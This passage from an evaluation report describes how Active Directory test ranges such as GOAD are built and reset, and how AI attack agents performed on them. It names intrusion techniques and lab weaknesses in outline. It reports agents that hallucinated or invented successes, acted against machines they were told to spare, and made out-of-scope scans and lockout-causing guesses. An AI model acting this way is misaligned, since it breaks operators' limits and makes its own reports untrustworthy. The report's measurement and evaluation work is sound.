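A gMSA can belong to groups and hold permissions, so a builder could place it in a chain of badly chosen rights. The chain itself would be in the controller's directory. Delegation is harder to judge because, although an administrator can give a gMSA delegation rights, a builder would have to check that a privileged user's ticket reaches the container and that an intruder there could use it.

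Certificate services cannot run in the standard container image, so testing an attack on certificate templates requires a VM with that role installed. Testing an attack across a domain trust requires a second domain with its own controller. By this point the builder is maintaining several Windows VMs, and would find it much easier to add an ordinary domain-joined VM than a Windows container, which needs its own host, credential file and borrowed account.

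### Samba in a Linux container

Samba can act as an AD domain controller without Windows. It is free software that lets Linux computers use Windows protocols for sharing files and checking logins. According to Ubuntu's *Provisioning a Samba Active Directory Domain Controller*, a Samba domain controller can authenticate both Linux and Windows users and computers.

Samba's set-up guide shows that installation creates a DNS service and a Kerberos realm, the Kerberos counterpart of a domain. Windows computers should generally be able to join a Samba domain without special effort, according to Samba's *Windows 2012 Server compatibility*.

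Samba is an ordinary Linux program, so it can share a Linux host's kernel. Putting it in a container takes some care, because Samba stores Windows-style file permissions in special attributes that some container set-ups block. The builder also has to preserve Samba's database while a test is running. Keeping clocks in sync is easier, because Linux containers on the same host all use the host's clock.

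Linux computers can also join a domain, and Microsoft mentions Winbind, a part of Samba, as one tool for this. A Linux container could therefore have its own machine account in a domain, while a Windows container could not. A builder could run a Samba domain controller, a file server and a few members entirely in Linux containers. Ubuntu recommends keeping the file server separate from the controller, which suits a range with several machines.

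Such a network could test much of what an intruder does in a domain. An agent could search a directory, guess domain passwords and follow a chain of excessive permissions. It could also try to crack a service account's password from a Kerberos ticket, because that weakness comes from how Kerberos encrypts tickets, not from Windows.

Samba does not reproduce all of AD. The Samba project says that it often leaves out some remote calls, which let one Windows computer have another perform a task, and that some of the calls it accepts do nothing. Intruders abuse some of these calls, for example by using a server's printing service to make it log in to a machine they choose. An agent that knew how to do this might fail against Samba only because the call had no effect.

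Samba also does not copy SYSVOL between domain controllers, so a builder who runs more than one has to copy the group policy files another way. It has no equivalent of Microsoft's certificate services, so testing attacks on certificate templates requires adding a Windows server.

The Samba version also limits a domain's functional level, which determines which generation of AD features the domain can use. Bartlett (2024), a Samba developer, wrote in *Clarification on Samba AD functional levels* that Samba 4.20 was the first version to support the 2012 R2 level "with any seriousness". That level dates from 2013, so a range that uses an older version of Samba would resemble a rather old Windows domain.

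These differences could distort results in either direction. An agent may fail because Samba lacks a function, or succeed because Samba lacks a protection that a current Windows server has. The absence of Windows members is probably a bigger problem. Linux members can store tickets and passwords, but they have no LSASS process and none of the Windows defences around it. Taking over a Samba domain would be good evidence that an agent understood directories and Kerberos, but much weaker evidence that it could move through a network of Windows computers.

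### A Windows VM inside a container

The remaining option is to run a hypervisor inside the container and use it to boot a full copy of Windows. The Kubernetes example that boots Windows 11 inside a Linux container works this way. Windows 11 can join a domain but cannot be a domain controller, so a builder who needs a controller could boot Windows Server instead.

Inside the VM, Windows has its own kernel, disk and machine account. It is not running as a container, so the restrictions on Windows containers do not apply. In principle, such VMs can include everything the attack families require, including certificate services and several domains.

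Packaging the VM in a container mainly makes it easier to manage, because researchers who already start their ranges with Docker or Kubernetes can use the same tools for a Windows machine. However, they have to give the container access to the host's virtualisation hardware. They also have to connect the VM to the range's network so that other machines can find the domain controller through DNS and reach all of its services, not just a single website.

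The packaging does not reduce the resources Windows needs. Inspect runs 32 sandboxes at once on a 16-processor host. If each sandbox contained a domain of five VMs, the host would have to run 160 VMs, which would need 640 GiB of memory at the Kubernetes example's minimum of 4 GiB each. The researcher would have to run far fewer attempts at once or buy many more servers.

Resetting the network also takes more care than replacing a web server. Microsoft advises companies not to use snapshots of virtual domain controllers, partly because of the numbering problem in replication. A range builder has an advantage over a company because nothing in the range needs to survive the test. If the builder restores all the controllers and members to the same saved moment at once, their change numbers and machine passwords should still match. Restoring only one machine from an older copy could break replication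 or leave that machine unable to log in.

The table compares the three stand-ins on each attack family. Its entries are inferred from what the software supports, not from attacks run on these networks.

| Attack family | Windows containers with gMSAs, plus a Windows controller in a VM | Samba controller and members in Linux containers | Windows VMs inside containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing domain passwords | Yes, against the controller | Yes | Yes |
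| Cracking passwords from tickets | Yes, if the builder adds a weak service account; the gMSA is a poor target | Yes, if the builder adds a weak service account | Yes |
| Reusing secrets left on machines | Partly: the gMSA's tickets, but no desktop sessions | Partly: Linux tickets and passwords, but no LSASS | Yes, if users or administrators have logged in |
| Relaying logins | Partly: scheduled logins and websites, but no file or print server in the standard image | Partly: some Windows calls are missing | Yes, if something logs in during the test |
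| Abusing permissions | Yes, in the controller's directory | Mostly | Yes |
| Abusing delegation | Uncertain for the container; possible with another Windows VM | Uncertain; depends on Samba's version and settings | Yes |
| Abusing certificate templates | Only with certificate services on a VM | No | Yes, with certificate services installed |
| Crossing trusts | Only with a second controller in a VM | Uncertain; depends on Samba's support for the type of trust | Yes, with a controller for each domain |

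## How are Active Directory labs built from virtual machines?

Several AI researchers have used Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free set of deliberately vulnerable Windows virtual machines that fits on one powerful PC. Its creator, Cyril Servières, is a penetration tester at the security company Orange Cyberdefense and publishes under the name Mayfly277. In Help Net Security's *GOAD*, he says his team urgently needed a test lab when Zerologon, a serious flaw in domain controllers, became public, and that new colleagues needed somewhere to practise. He maintains the lab mostly in his own time, according to Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD*.

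### Five servers and two simulated users

GOAD, which takes its names from *Game of Thrones*, has five servers in three domains, according to Orange Cyberdefense's documentation. The sevenkingdoms domain has only a domain controller. Its child domain, north, has its own controller and a server called castelblack, which hosts a website, a database and shared files. These two domains form one forest. The third domain, essos, is a separate forest with a controller and a server called braavos, which hosts another database and more shared files.

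Trusts connect all three domains. Dos Santos describes these trusts as two-way, with the filtering between the two forests partly switched off. He lists all five machines as Windows Server 2019, but the documentation lists the two essos machines as Server 2016. Happe and Cito also report a mix of the two versions. The difference could matter because some of the older flaws in GOAD depend on the essos machines.

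GOAD's simulated company has no real users, so scripts play two of them. One acts as Robb Stark every three minutes, and the other as Eddard Stark, a domain administrator, every five. Both look for a machine through LLMNR, an old protocol that Windows computers use to request an address from others on the local network. An intruder can answer falsely and receive a login attempt meant for another machine. Happe and Cito explain that common attacks of this kind depend on the simulated users. An agent also has to listen long enough to catch a request. Happe and Cito's software stopped any command after ten minutes, which still left time for both scripts to run.

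GOAD has examples of all eight attack families:

| Attack family | Examples in GOAD |
|---|---|
| Guessing domain passwords | A user whose password is his username; another whose password is a season and a year |
| Cracking passwords from tickets | A user account that also runs a service; two accounts exempt from the encrypted-time check |
| Reusing secrets left on machines | The same password on several computers; passwords in shared folders; Robb's credentials in LSASS memory |
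| Relaying logins | Servers that do not require signed messages; the two simulated users |
| Abusing permissions | A chain of eight accounts and groups that ends at a domain controller |
| Abusing delegation | Unconstrained delegation and a more restricted form |
| Abusing certificate templates | A certificate server in essos with several badly configured templates |
| Crossing trusts | A parent and child domain; a second forest; groups with members from other domains |

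The chain of permissions shows deliberate design. Tywin Lannister can reset Jaime's password, and Jaime can edit Joffrey's account. Five more links lead from Joffrey to Stannis Baratheon, who has full control of the sevenkingdoms domain controller's computer account. An administrator who saw any one of these rights alone might think it harmless.

Some weaknesses fall outside these families. Mayfly277's *Game Of Active Directory v2* describes a link between the two database servers that lets an intruder move from one forest to the other without a Windows login. The announcement also lists bugs that Microsoft has since fixed, including Zerologon and PrintNightmare, a flaw in the Windows printing service.

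### Smaller and larger versions

GOAD-Light leaves out essos and has three VMs, two domains and one forest. It therefore cannot be used to test attacks between forests or across the linked databases, and it lacks some certificate weaknesses and older flaws. MINILAB has only one domain controller and one Windows 10 workstation. The SCCM version has four VMs and adds the Microsoft software that companies use to install programs and updates on many computers.

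Two versions are challenges rather than practice labs. Ninja Hacker Academy has five VMs, all up to date and running Microsoft's Defender antivirus, and players get no map. The newer Dracarys has two Windows Server 2025 machines and an Ubuntu Linux server joined to the domain, according to Mayfly277's *Dracarys*. The player starts from the Linux server, so this version would suit a test of whether an agent can move from Linux into Windows.

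The standard lab's five machines are all servers, so none resembles Dana's workstation. Researchers can fill this gap with an extension that adds a Windows 10 workstation with protection against credential theft from LSASS. Another extension adds Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, which needs at least 12 GB of memory by itself.

Orange Cyberdefense recommends 24 GB of memory for GOAD and 20 GB for GOAD-Light, and about 115 GB of disk space. In their replication report, Happe and Cito measured 20 GB of memory and 103 GB of disk for the five servers. They gave the attacker's Linux machine another 16 GB of memory and said the whole set-up needs at least 48 GB. A researcher can buy a PC like that fairly easily, but it will run only one attempt at a time.

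### From an empty Windows machine to a saved lab

GOAD uses trial versions of Windows that expire after 180 days, so its developers do not distribute prebuilt servers. Each user has to build their own copy, in two or three stages.

On Proxmox, the builder first uses a program called Packer to make a template for each version of Windows, which the hypervisor copies for every server that needs it. On a desktop hypervisor such as VirtualBox or VMware, the builder skips this step, and Vagrant downloads ready-made Windows images instead. Five VMs are then created from the templates or images. At this point they are ordinary Windows machines with no domain.

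Most of the work comes in the last stage, when a program called Ansible configures the machines from written instructions and a separate file that lists the users, groups, passwords and permissions. In an older version of the instructions, *GOAD (Game Of Active Directory)*, Ansible creates the domains and joins the servers to them, then sets up the trusts, and then adds the users and groups. After that it installs the web and database servers, links groups across the domains, installs certificate services, sets the permissions, and finally adds the remaining weaknesses. The order matters because, for example, a group in one domain cannot accept a member from another until the trust between them works.

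Installation often fails partway. GOAD's installer tries each set of instructions up to three times, and Orange Cyberdefense advises users to wait a few minutes and run a failed step again, since most errors come from Windows responding slowly. The author does not know what causes one intermittent error, in the groups that span domains, and uses the documentation to ask readers for help.

Happe and Cito found that installing GOAD took two to three hours. They switched from VirtualBox to VMware because VirtualBox was unstable. They also had to remove a database management program from the instructions because Microsoft no longer offered the download. Their report gives the exact version of GOAD they installed, which matters because the developers keep adding weaknesses to the lab.

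Once the lab works, the builder can take a snapshot of each machine, a saved state that the hypervisor can later restore. Before this step, Dos Santos used a checklist to confirm that the planted weaknesses were present. Without such a check, an agent could fail at an attack because the lab did not support it.

### Ludus and Elastic's example

Ludus is open-source software for building ranges on Proxmox. Proxmox can already run the VMs, connect them and take snapshots. Ludus adds the ability to build the whole range from a single file that lists each machine's template, memory and network. Ludus' guide *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)* describes two ways to install GOAD. Users can build it from a ready-made range description or use GOAD's own installer, which takes "a few hours". The guide recommends taking a snapshot before the first attack in both cases.

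In *Automating GOAD and Live Malware Labs*, published by the software company Elastic, Palmer and Chen built a GOAD lab to test whether Elastic's security product detected attacks on it. They first set up a monitoring policy in Elastic's cloud service, which gave them an enrolment code. They put the code in the Ludus file, which also gave each GOAD server 4 GB of memory and two processors. When Ludus built the range, Ansible installed the monitoring program on every machine, and each machine registered itself with the cloud service.

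Palmer and Chen also added a Linux server with a working copy of a real backdoor. Such a machine should not have internet access, but the monitoring programs had to reach Elastic's cloud, so Palmer and Chen used Ludus's testing mode, which blocks internet traffic except to addresses the builder allows. They put the attacker's machine on a separate network to represent an outsider, and note that moving it onto GOAD's network would turn the exercise into an assumed-breach test.

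The team's post lists a detection rule for each of seven attack steps, including some rules the team wrote itself. The post promotes Elastic's product and does not report how often the rules missed an attack or raised a false alarm. It is therefore better evidence that a small team can add monitoring to a Windows lab than that the monitoring works well.

David (2025) writes in *LudusHound* that most labs have generic set-ups. His tool uses Ludus to build a working copy of a real directory from a map made with BloodHound, a program that traces who has rights over what. A company could use the copy to test an agent against the mistakes in its own directory instead of those in GOAD.

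### Why a domain is harder to reset than a container

Returning a VM to a snapshot is almost as simple as replacing a container. But the servers in a domain may not work together afterward, even if each was restored correctly, because they share passwords and directory data and their clocks have to agree.

When a machine is restored with its memory, its clock may at first show the time of the snapshot. Kerberos tolerates only small differences between clocks, so the machines need to correct theirs before the test begins. Tickets saved in memory may expire once the clocks are corrected, as a ten-hour ticket in a snapshot from last week would. If a builder logged in as an administrator just to leave credentials for the agent to find, those tickets might be useless until Windows requested new ones. GOAD's scripts reduce this problem by continuing to act as users. Dos Santos restored a clean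 snapshot between runs but still names ticket lifetimes as one reason results varied.

Restoring only some of the servers can leave machine account passwords mismatched. If castelblack had made its monthly password change after the snapshot, restoring it alone would bring back its old password while the domain controller kept the new one. The older GOAD instructions include a warning that restoring a snapshot "could break servers relationship" and a script to reset the servers' passwords. Restoring all five machines together should avoid the mismatch and protect the trusts, which also depend on shared passwords.

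According to Microsoft's *Things to consider when you host Active Directory domain controllers*, a domain controller does not recognise a hypervisor snapshot as a backup when the snapshot is taken. However, if the hypervisor supplies the VM identifier that protects virtual controllers, the controller treats a return to the snapshot as a restoration from backup. Microsoft's *Virtualized Domain Controller Deployment and Configuration* explains that any changes the controller had not yet sent to other controllers are then lost permanently. This loss is harmless in a range, where the researcher wants the changes to disappear.

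Without that protection, other controllers may detect that the restored one is out of sync. According to Microsoft's *31 days of our favorite things*, Active Directory then stops the restored controller from exchanging changes with the others and pauses the service through which users and computers change their passwords.

Restoring all the controllers together can cause a different failure. According to ADSecurity, each restored controller may treat its copy of SYSVOL, the folder with the group policy files, as non-authoritative. It then looks for a partner with an authoritative copy, but all its partners are doing the same. In a range with several controllers per domain, the builder would have to make one copy authoritative.

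GOAD mostly avoids this because each domain has only one controller. Servières dropped a second one in version 2 to save resources. But the controllers of sevenkingdoms and north still share some data because they belong to the same forest, and the installer has a step that synchronises them, so it is safer to restore them together. GOAD is simpler than a company-sized range and therefore easier to reset, but it doesn't reproduce how a large domain normally runs.

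Snapshots also do not stop trial licences from expiring. Once a restored server corrects its clock, its 180-day trial is counted from the original installation. The optional Windows 10 workstation has a 90-day trial. A study that lasts longer needs paid licences or a new build, and the new build may differ from the first if a download has changed or disappeared.

Updates and hosting can change which attacks work in a lab even when its layout stays the same. Sunkavally (2025), in *NodeZero® vs. GOAD*, describes a version of GOAD that the security company Horizon3.ai used to demonstrate its automated attack tool. The company installed all the latest updates, so attackers could not exploit known programming errors. It also ran the lab on Amazon's cloud, where LLMNR and similar old protocols were disabled. Attacks that use weak passwords or bad permissions would still work after both changes,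 because those weaknesses come from how the builder configured the domain. Two researchers can therefore both report results "on GOAD" after testing agents on rather different sets of weaknesses.

To reset a lab, Dos Santos used snapshots, while Happe and Cito recommend rebuilding after every run because their agent's actions are invasive and destructive. They tested five model configurations six times each. Rebuilding for all 30 runs would take 60 to 90 hours, in addition to the runs themselves, which lasted up to two hours each. Snapshots save most of the rebuilding time. Researchers could repeat the checklist of weaknesses after restoring each snapshot to check that the lab was restored correctly.

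### Ranges sold for testing AI

Some testers pay a specialist to build and run the range. SpecterOps, the security company behind BloodHound, sells this service as *Cyber Ranges for AI*, with dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones. The company hosts the ranges and can run several copies at once, so the customer does not have to deal with snapshots and licences. Each scenario has at least one known route to completion, which would let a tester record how far an agent got even if it did not finish. SpecterOps also offers comparisons with human completion rates.

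UK AISI, a SpecterOps customer, thanks the company in a quotation on the same page for designing and building ranges that are "foundational" to its research on multi-step attacks. This is good evidence that a government tester used the company's work. SpecterOps also calls its service neutral and says that current models struggle with large networks, but it sells such networks and so has a commercial interest in both claims. The page does not mention Windows or Active Directory, so it does not show which ranges contain a domain.

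Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* describes AI Range, a service from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking exercises. The service tests AI agents and people side by side, with thousands of targets for attack and defence. The company says AI Range resembles complex business networks, but the article does not mention Windows or Active Directory.

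Hack The Box knows how to build a domain. In *Professional lab scenarios*, Gordon lists its simulated company networks for human customers. Some have dozens of machines, and one, called Intercept, is an advanced Active Directory lab. But Gordon does not link these labs to AI Range. Anyone who wants to use either company's product as evidence about enterprise intrusion should ask for a list of the machines and domains in the scenario.

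### The limits of GOAD as a measure

GOAD has far more weaknesses than a typical network of its size. Orange Cyberdefense says that anyone who treats the main labs as a challenge will find them "too easy due to the number of vulns". It compares GOAD to DVWA, a deliberately flawed practice website, and recommends Ninja Hacker Academy for a harder challenge. The documentation lists 27 GOAD users, and all but three have a note beside their names. In a real company, an intruder would have to search through many ordinary accounts to find a useful one.

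An agent that takes over GOAD has completed at least one of many possible routes. It might still miss the only route through a better-maintained network. Failure is easier to interpret than success, provided the lab was working, because the agent had so many chances to succeed.

The number of weaknesses also makes percentages hard to compare. Happe and Cito considered GOAD's published maps unsuitable as a fixed baseline because the developers keep adding attack routes and the maps do not show all of them. If a researcher reports that an agent found 80% of the weaknesses, the figure depends on which weaknesses the researcher counted.

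Another problem is that GOAD's solutions are public. Mayfly277 had published 13 parts of a walkthrough by April 2023, and the lab's configuration files are free to download. OWASP's *Game of Active Directory*, an entry in a directory of practice targets, lists nearly 8,000 GitHub stars for the project, so there are probably many other write-ups. A model may have learned the names, passwords and attack routes during training. Happe and Cito looked for this by checking whether an agent used passwords before it could have found them in the lab. Changing the names and passwords would make memorizing them less useful, but a model could still remember which kinds of attack work.

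GOAD also has no active defenders by default. Defender antivirus runs on four of the five servers, but nobody reads its alerts, investigates strange logins, or removes a conspicuous agent from the network. Researchers can add either of two monitoring systems as extensions, or follow Palmer and Chen's example, but these mainly record what happens. Palmer and Chen set their software to detect attacks rather than block them, so an agent could have triggered every alert and still taken over the domain. To test whether an agent can withstand defenders' responses, researchers would also need a person or program to disable accounts and disconnect machines during the attack.

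## How have AI agents performed in the Game of Active Directory?

In early 2025, the best AI agent tried on Game of Active Directory (GOAD) took over about two user accounts in a two-hour run. In 2026, agents with newer models took over all three of the lab's domains in most of their runs. The studies are hard to compare because their agents had different starting points and they measured success differently. GOAD's solutions are also public, so the models may have learned some of them in training.

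### Cochise, the first agent on GOAD

Happe and Cito, of TU Wien, built an agent called cochise and first released their study of it in February 2025. The agent then used two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. The peer-reviewed version of the study, published that August, compares five set-ups.

A language model by itself only writes text. Cochise is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and checks. It divides the work between a planner and an executor:

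1. The planner writes a to-do list in the form of a tree, with larger tasks split into smaller ones. At the start the list has only two or three entries, such as finding out which machines are on the network.
2. The planner picks the next task and passes it to the executor, along with whatever the executor needs to know, such as a password from an earlier task.
3. The executor writes a command, and cochise runs it on a Linux machine inside the lab network. The executor reads the result and decides what to try next. It gets up to ten rounds per task.
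4. The executor reports what it found, and the planner updates the list. A fresh executor, with no memory of earlier tasks, takes the next one.

In one run described by Happe and Cito, with o1 as the planner, the agent obtained login data encrypted with the password of a user called Missandei, but two cracking programs could not read it. The planner noted the problem and added tasks to check the format and capture the data again. The second capture worked, and the agent cracked the password and confirmed it by logging in.

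The test began from an assumed breach, with the agent in control of the Linux machine but without a domain account. Nobody told the agent that the network was GOAD. In their published prompt, Happe and Cito asked it to collect as many accounts as possible and finally to become domain administrator. The prompt also supplied a range of network addresses, a list of possible usernames and a large list of leaked passwords.

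The usernames stood in for research that an intruder would do beforehand. They helped the agents, which needed valid names to guess passwords or to find accounts exempt from the encrypted-time check. Happe and Cito also told the models that the year was 2022 and that all the users dated from that year, which was a useful hint because one of GOAD's users has a password made of a season and a year.

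Happe and Cito forbade the models to attack the machines that ran the experiment or to lock accounts. The models could use the list of leaked passwords only for cracking, not for live logins. They also had to avoid programs that take a long time to set up. In an early trial, the model had installed a vulnerability scanner whose first update can take six hours.

Happe and Cito ran each set-up six times, for up to two hours per run. They chose six because the combination of o1 and GPT-4o took that many runs before two in a row turned up nothing new. They counted an account as compromised only if the agent had extracted its password or successfully used its hash or ticket.

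Happe and Cito found that o1 as planner with GPT-4o as executor did best, taking an average of 1.83 accounts per run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.83. Both set-ups included a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o alone and DeepSeek-V3, which lack this training, averaged 0.33. GOAD had 30 user accounts and three service accounts at the time, so even the best set-up took only about one in eighteen per run.

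The o1 runs cost $23.28 each on average. Happe and Cito calculate a cost of $17.56 per account, though dividing the total cost by the total number of accounts gives about $13. A run with DeepSeek-V3 cost 26 cents.

Many of the failures came from basic mistakes. In the o1 runs, about 36% of the executor's commands were invalid, and one password-cracking program failed 94% of the time. The planner sometimes left out a password that the executor needed, or replaced a hash with a placeholder. Agents also spent five or more tasks in a row on one idea while ignoring others. They listed harder attacks, such as abusing unconstrained delegation or reusing stolen hashes, but the planner never chose them.

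Alibaba's Qwen3, a small model that can run on local hardware, did worst. It routinely hallucinated successful attacks, and it targeted machines that the prompt had told it to leave alone.

Three professional penetration testers reviewed the logs and noted attacks that had almost worked. The near misses Happe and Cito list include aiming the right attack at the right server but naming the wrong domain, and reading a list of accounts without noticing the passwords in their descriptions. Another was a phishing campaign on a network with no outgoing mail server and nobody to read the messages. A model that made fewer of these mistakes could get much further without knowing any new attacks.

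### Whole domains in 2026

In *Cochise*, Happe and Cito (2026) tested a newer version of their harness with Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model took over at least one domain in all five of its runs, and all three domains in three of them.

Opus took over about 38 accounts an hour at a cost of $21.35 an hour, while Gemini took over about 16 an hour at $1.75 an hour. Averaged over the five runs, each account cost 74 cents with Opus and 11 cents with Gemini.

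The best set-up in 2025 compromised fewer than one account an hour. Comparing these rates exaggerates the progress, because an agent that controls a domain controller can copy the password hashes of everyone in the domain at once. Cochise did this in one of the runs Happe and Cito illustrate. The number of domains taken over is a better measure of progress, and it has also changed a lot. After the 2025 study, it was still unclear whether an agent could take over a domain at all.

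Some of the improvement may come from the harness. The planner and executor now both record their findings in a shared store, which should stop passwords from getting lost between them. But the whole harness is only 630 lines of code, and Happe and Cito attribute its attacking ability to the models. Three other harnesses they measured have 3 to 15 times as much core code. The developers of one of these, PentestGPT, had compared their own agent with an earlier version of cochise.

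Happe and Cito also made trial runs with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness for programming tasks that has no way to manage long attacks. It carried out a first successful attack but got no further. They tested it with only one model, so they do not conclude that simple harnesses in general would fail.

Five runs are too few to say how reliable these agents are. Three successes in five are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. In Netidee's *How We Got Here?* (2026), Happe calls consistency one of the most important open problems, since a professional tester has little use for a system that succeeds one time in ten. Criminals may care less, because they can attack many companies and need only some attempts to work.

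Happe and Cito think that GOAD is now so easy that it can't measure much further progress. They compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company, with common weaknesses and no barriers between the machines. They suggest testing agents on networks with fewer weaknesses, several separate parts or active defenders.

### A vendor's 14-minute result

The fastest reported time for completing GOAD is 14 minutes, and it comes from a company advertising its product. The security company Horizon3.ai announced the result for its automated attack tool in *Horizon3's NodeZero® Becomes First AI to Fully Solve Game of Active Directory* (2025). The company calls this 50 times faster than human experts, who it says typically need 12 to 16 hours, but it gives no source for the human times.

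According to Sunkavally, the run on Horizon3.ai's fully updated copy of the lab started with a search of the network and ended with control of the domains and forest.

It is unclear whether a language model did any of this. Horizon3.ai calls NodeZero an AI, but says "graph-driven orchestration" chooses its next moves and does not mention a language model as part of the product. In the same announcement, the company contrasts NodeZero with language models such as GPT-4o, which it says could not reliably carry out attacks across several machines. Ordinary software can work through a network very quickly if its developers have programmed the attacks in advance, so the result is evidence that automation can solve GOAD fast, but not that a language model can.

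### Nine models in NeuroSploit

The largest comparison of models on GOAD is by dos Santos, an independent researcher who tested nine models in NeuroSploit, a harness he built. Unlike cochise, NeuroSploit contains a good deal of knowledge about how to attack a domain, with 22 written playbooks for individual Active Directory techniques and seven for attacks that combine several.

A playbook lists the tools to use, the decisions the model will face and what counts as success. NeuroSploit first surveys the network, then starts the playbooks that match what it found. If it finds a certificate server, for example, it starts the playbook on certificate templates. When a step fails, NeuroSploit tries another route instead of letting the model repeat itself. A second model checks each finding.

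Dos Santos gave the agents the username and password of an ordinary domain user and a list of the five servers and their domains. Each model had three runs of up to eight hours. He measured how many of 14 categories of technique each model carried out, and how long it took to gain the ability to copy password data from all three domains. The table shows the median results.

| Model | Categories covered | Minutes to take three domains | Cost of a run |
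|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 118 | $124.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 128 | $106.20 |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 130 | $94.70 |
| GLM 5.3 | 100% | 132 | $80.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 134 | $112.40 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 100% | 141 | $71.50 |
| Kimi k3 | 96% | 148 | $74.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 152 | $89.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 182 | $72.30 |

He then ran the three Claude models without NeuroSploit. They had the same starting account and hacking tools, but only a short prompt in place of the playbooks and checks. He reports that their coverage fell to 54% for Opus 4.8, 39% for Opus 4.7 and 21% for Opus 4.6. He concludes from this that the harness matters more than the model.

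### Counting the categories again

Dos Santos defines coverage as the share of the 14 categories that an agent confirmed with evidence. His table of results marks each category as confirmed, attempted but incomplete, or not attempted. Counting those marks again gives different percentages for the models without NeuroSploit. (A few cells are blank, and the recount treats them as not attempted.)

| Model without NeuroSploit | Confirmed | Incomplete | Coverage, confirmed only | Coverage with half credit for incomplete | Figure dos Santos reports |
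|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 3 | 50% | 61% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 5 | 21% | 39% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 3 | 14% | 25% | 21% |

Neither way of counting reproduces all three of his figures. With NeuroSploit, Opus 4.6 confirmed 13 categories and left one incomplete, which gives 96% only if the incomplete category earns half credit. By his definition, the score should be 93%. If he had given half credit throughout, two of the three models without NeuroSploit would have scored higher than he reports.

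The errors are small compared with the gap between the two conditions. Dos Santos's choice of categories is a bigger problem, because they closely follow the playbooks. One category is detecting whether an intruder has left a way to get back in. NeuroSploit has a playbook for this, but the prompt for the unassisted models covered only enumerating, attacking and gaining privileges, so unsurprisingly none of them tried it. Dos Santos also scored every agent on seven multi-step attacks, the same seven for which he had written playbooks.

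He also reports that Opus 4.8 with NeuroSploit found all 31 weaknesses planted in GOAD. But 31 is NeuroSploit's own count of its findings, and GOAD has no complete official list of weaknesses to check it against.

Results from cochise are another reason to doubt that a model needs playbooks. With dos Santos's bare prompt and no NeuroSploit, Opus 4.7 confirmed only three categories and had not taken all three domains after eight hours. In cochise, the same model took all three domains in three of five runs, without playbooks or an initial domain account. The two tests differed in other ways, but the bare prompt was probably a weak baseline. A model seems to need some help planning and remembering what it has found, which a few hundred lines of code can provide.

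The playbooks may help more with thoroughness, because an agent with a playbook for each technique is less likely to skip weaknesses. That matters to a company that hires a tester to find them all, but less to an intruder, who needs only one route to the domain controller.

### Details that do not match the lab

Parts of dos Santos's account conflict with GOAD's documentation. He reports finding the misconfigured certificate templates in the sevenkingdoms domain, while the documentation puts them in essos. He also lists a linked database server in sevenkingdoms. According to the documentation, that domain has only a domain controller, and the two linked databases are in north and essos.

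Some of the lab's best-known features are missing from his results. His list of 22 representative findings does not include the long chain of permissions from Tywin Lannister to the sevenkingdoms domain controller. He also says NeuroSploit did not use its playbook for LLMNR, an old protocol for finding machines by name, because it detected no LLMNR traffic. GOAD's two simulated users send LLMNR requests every few minutes, but NeuroSploit ran in a container without direct access to the host's network, which might have kept it from detecting them.

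Other details conflict with each other:

- He calls the lab GOAD version 2 in one place and 5.1.2 in another.
- His description of the experiment implies nine runs without NeuroSploit, but his analysis of failures counts 27.
- He describes GPT-6 Astra as an October 2026 model and says he tested it on 15 September.

These could be slips in the writing, or he may have changed the lab without saying so. Either way, his exact times and percentages need independent replication before anyone relies on them. That should be possible, since NeuroSploit is open source and he lists the versions of his tools. The broad finding that 2026 models can take over all three domains is better supported, because Happe and Cito reached it independently with a different harness.

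### Careless agents and false successes

Nobody watches GOAD for intruders, so an agent can be careless with little consequence. In a real company, an agent that locked dozens of accounts would disrupt people's work and probably alert the defenders.

Dos Santos reports that, without NeuroSploit, Opus 4.8 made four rounds of password guesses that would have locked accounts in a real company. It also tried to copy an entire password database and scanned three ranges of addresses outside the lab. However, the instruction he quotes did not forbid any of this. Qwen3's behaviour in the 2025 cochise runs is more worrying, because that prompt specified which machines to leave alone.

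NeuroSploit has safety checks outside the model's control, which intervened 23 times during a run with Opus 4.8. Of their 13 blocks, ten were of claims the model had not proved, and only three stopped actions on the network: two changes to the directory and one scan outside the permitted range. The checks also slowed password guessing three times.

The unproved claims make agents' own reports an unreliable measure of their performance. Without NeuroSploit, the Claude models reported seven to nine false findings per run. In 38% of these, the model had invented the output of a command, and in another 34% it had mistaken an error message for success. For example, a model might treat a failed connection as proof that it had gained access.

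Researchers therefore need to check agents' reported successes against the lab itself. In the 2025 study, Happe and Cito used GOAD's configuration file to check the accounts that agents reported, and let the professional testers repeat attacks and try out passwords. Dos Santos also had experts review the findings.

### Could the models have memorised the answers?

Any of these models may have seen GOAD's public walkthroughs in training. Happe and Cito searched their 2025 logs for passwords that an agent used before it could have discovered them, and found none.

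This check would not be enough for the models of 2026, because a memorised password can look like a good guess. Happe and Cito found that even the 2025 models noticed the *Game of Thrones* theme without prompting and invented passwords to match. If such a guess works, a reader cannot tell from the log whether the model invented or remembered it.

A model might also remember where the weaknesses are without remembering any passwords. It could go straight to the certificate server in essos, for example, and ignore dozens of less promising leads, wasting less time than it would on an unfamiliar network. Every step would still appear in the right order, because the agent would find each password before using it.

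There is also more material to learn from than in 2025. Happe and Cito have published full logs of their agents' attacks on GOAD. These logs help other researchers but could end up in training data, so later models may have been trained on both human walkthroughs and step-by-step records of earlier AI attempts.

In the 2026 studies, Happe and Cito report no new check for memorised answers, and dos Santos does not list memorisation as a limitation. He also told the unassisted models that they were attacking GOAD and gave them its layout, which would have made it easier for them to recall a walkthrough.

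Still, memorisation is unlikely to explain all of the progress. The walkthroughs were already public when o1 and GPT-4o averaged fewer than two accounts per run. Without NeuroSploit, Opus 4.8 never tried to abuse certificate templates, even though it knew the lab's name and GOAD's documentation lists this weakness. An agent also has to make its tools work on a live network and recover from errors, and many of the 2025 runs failed at this.

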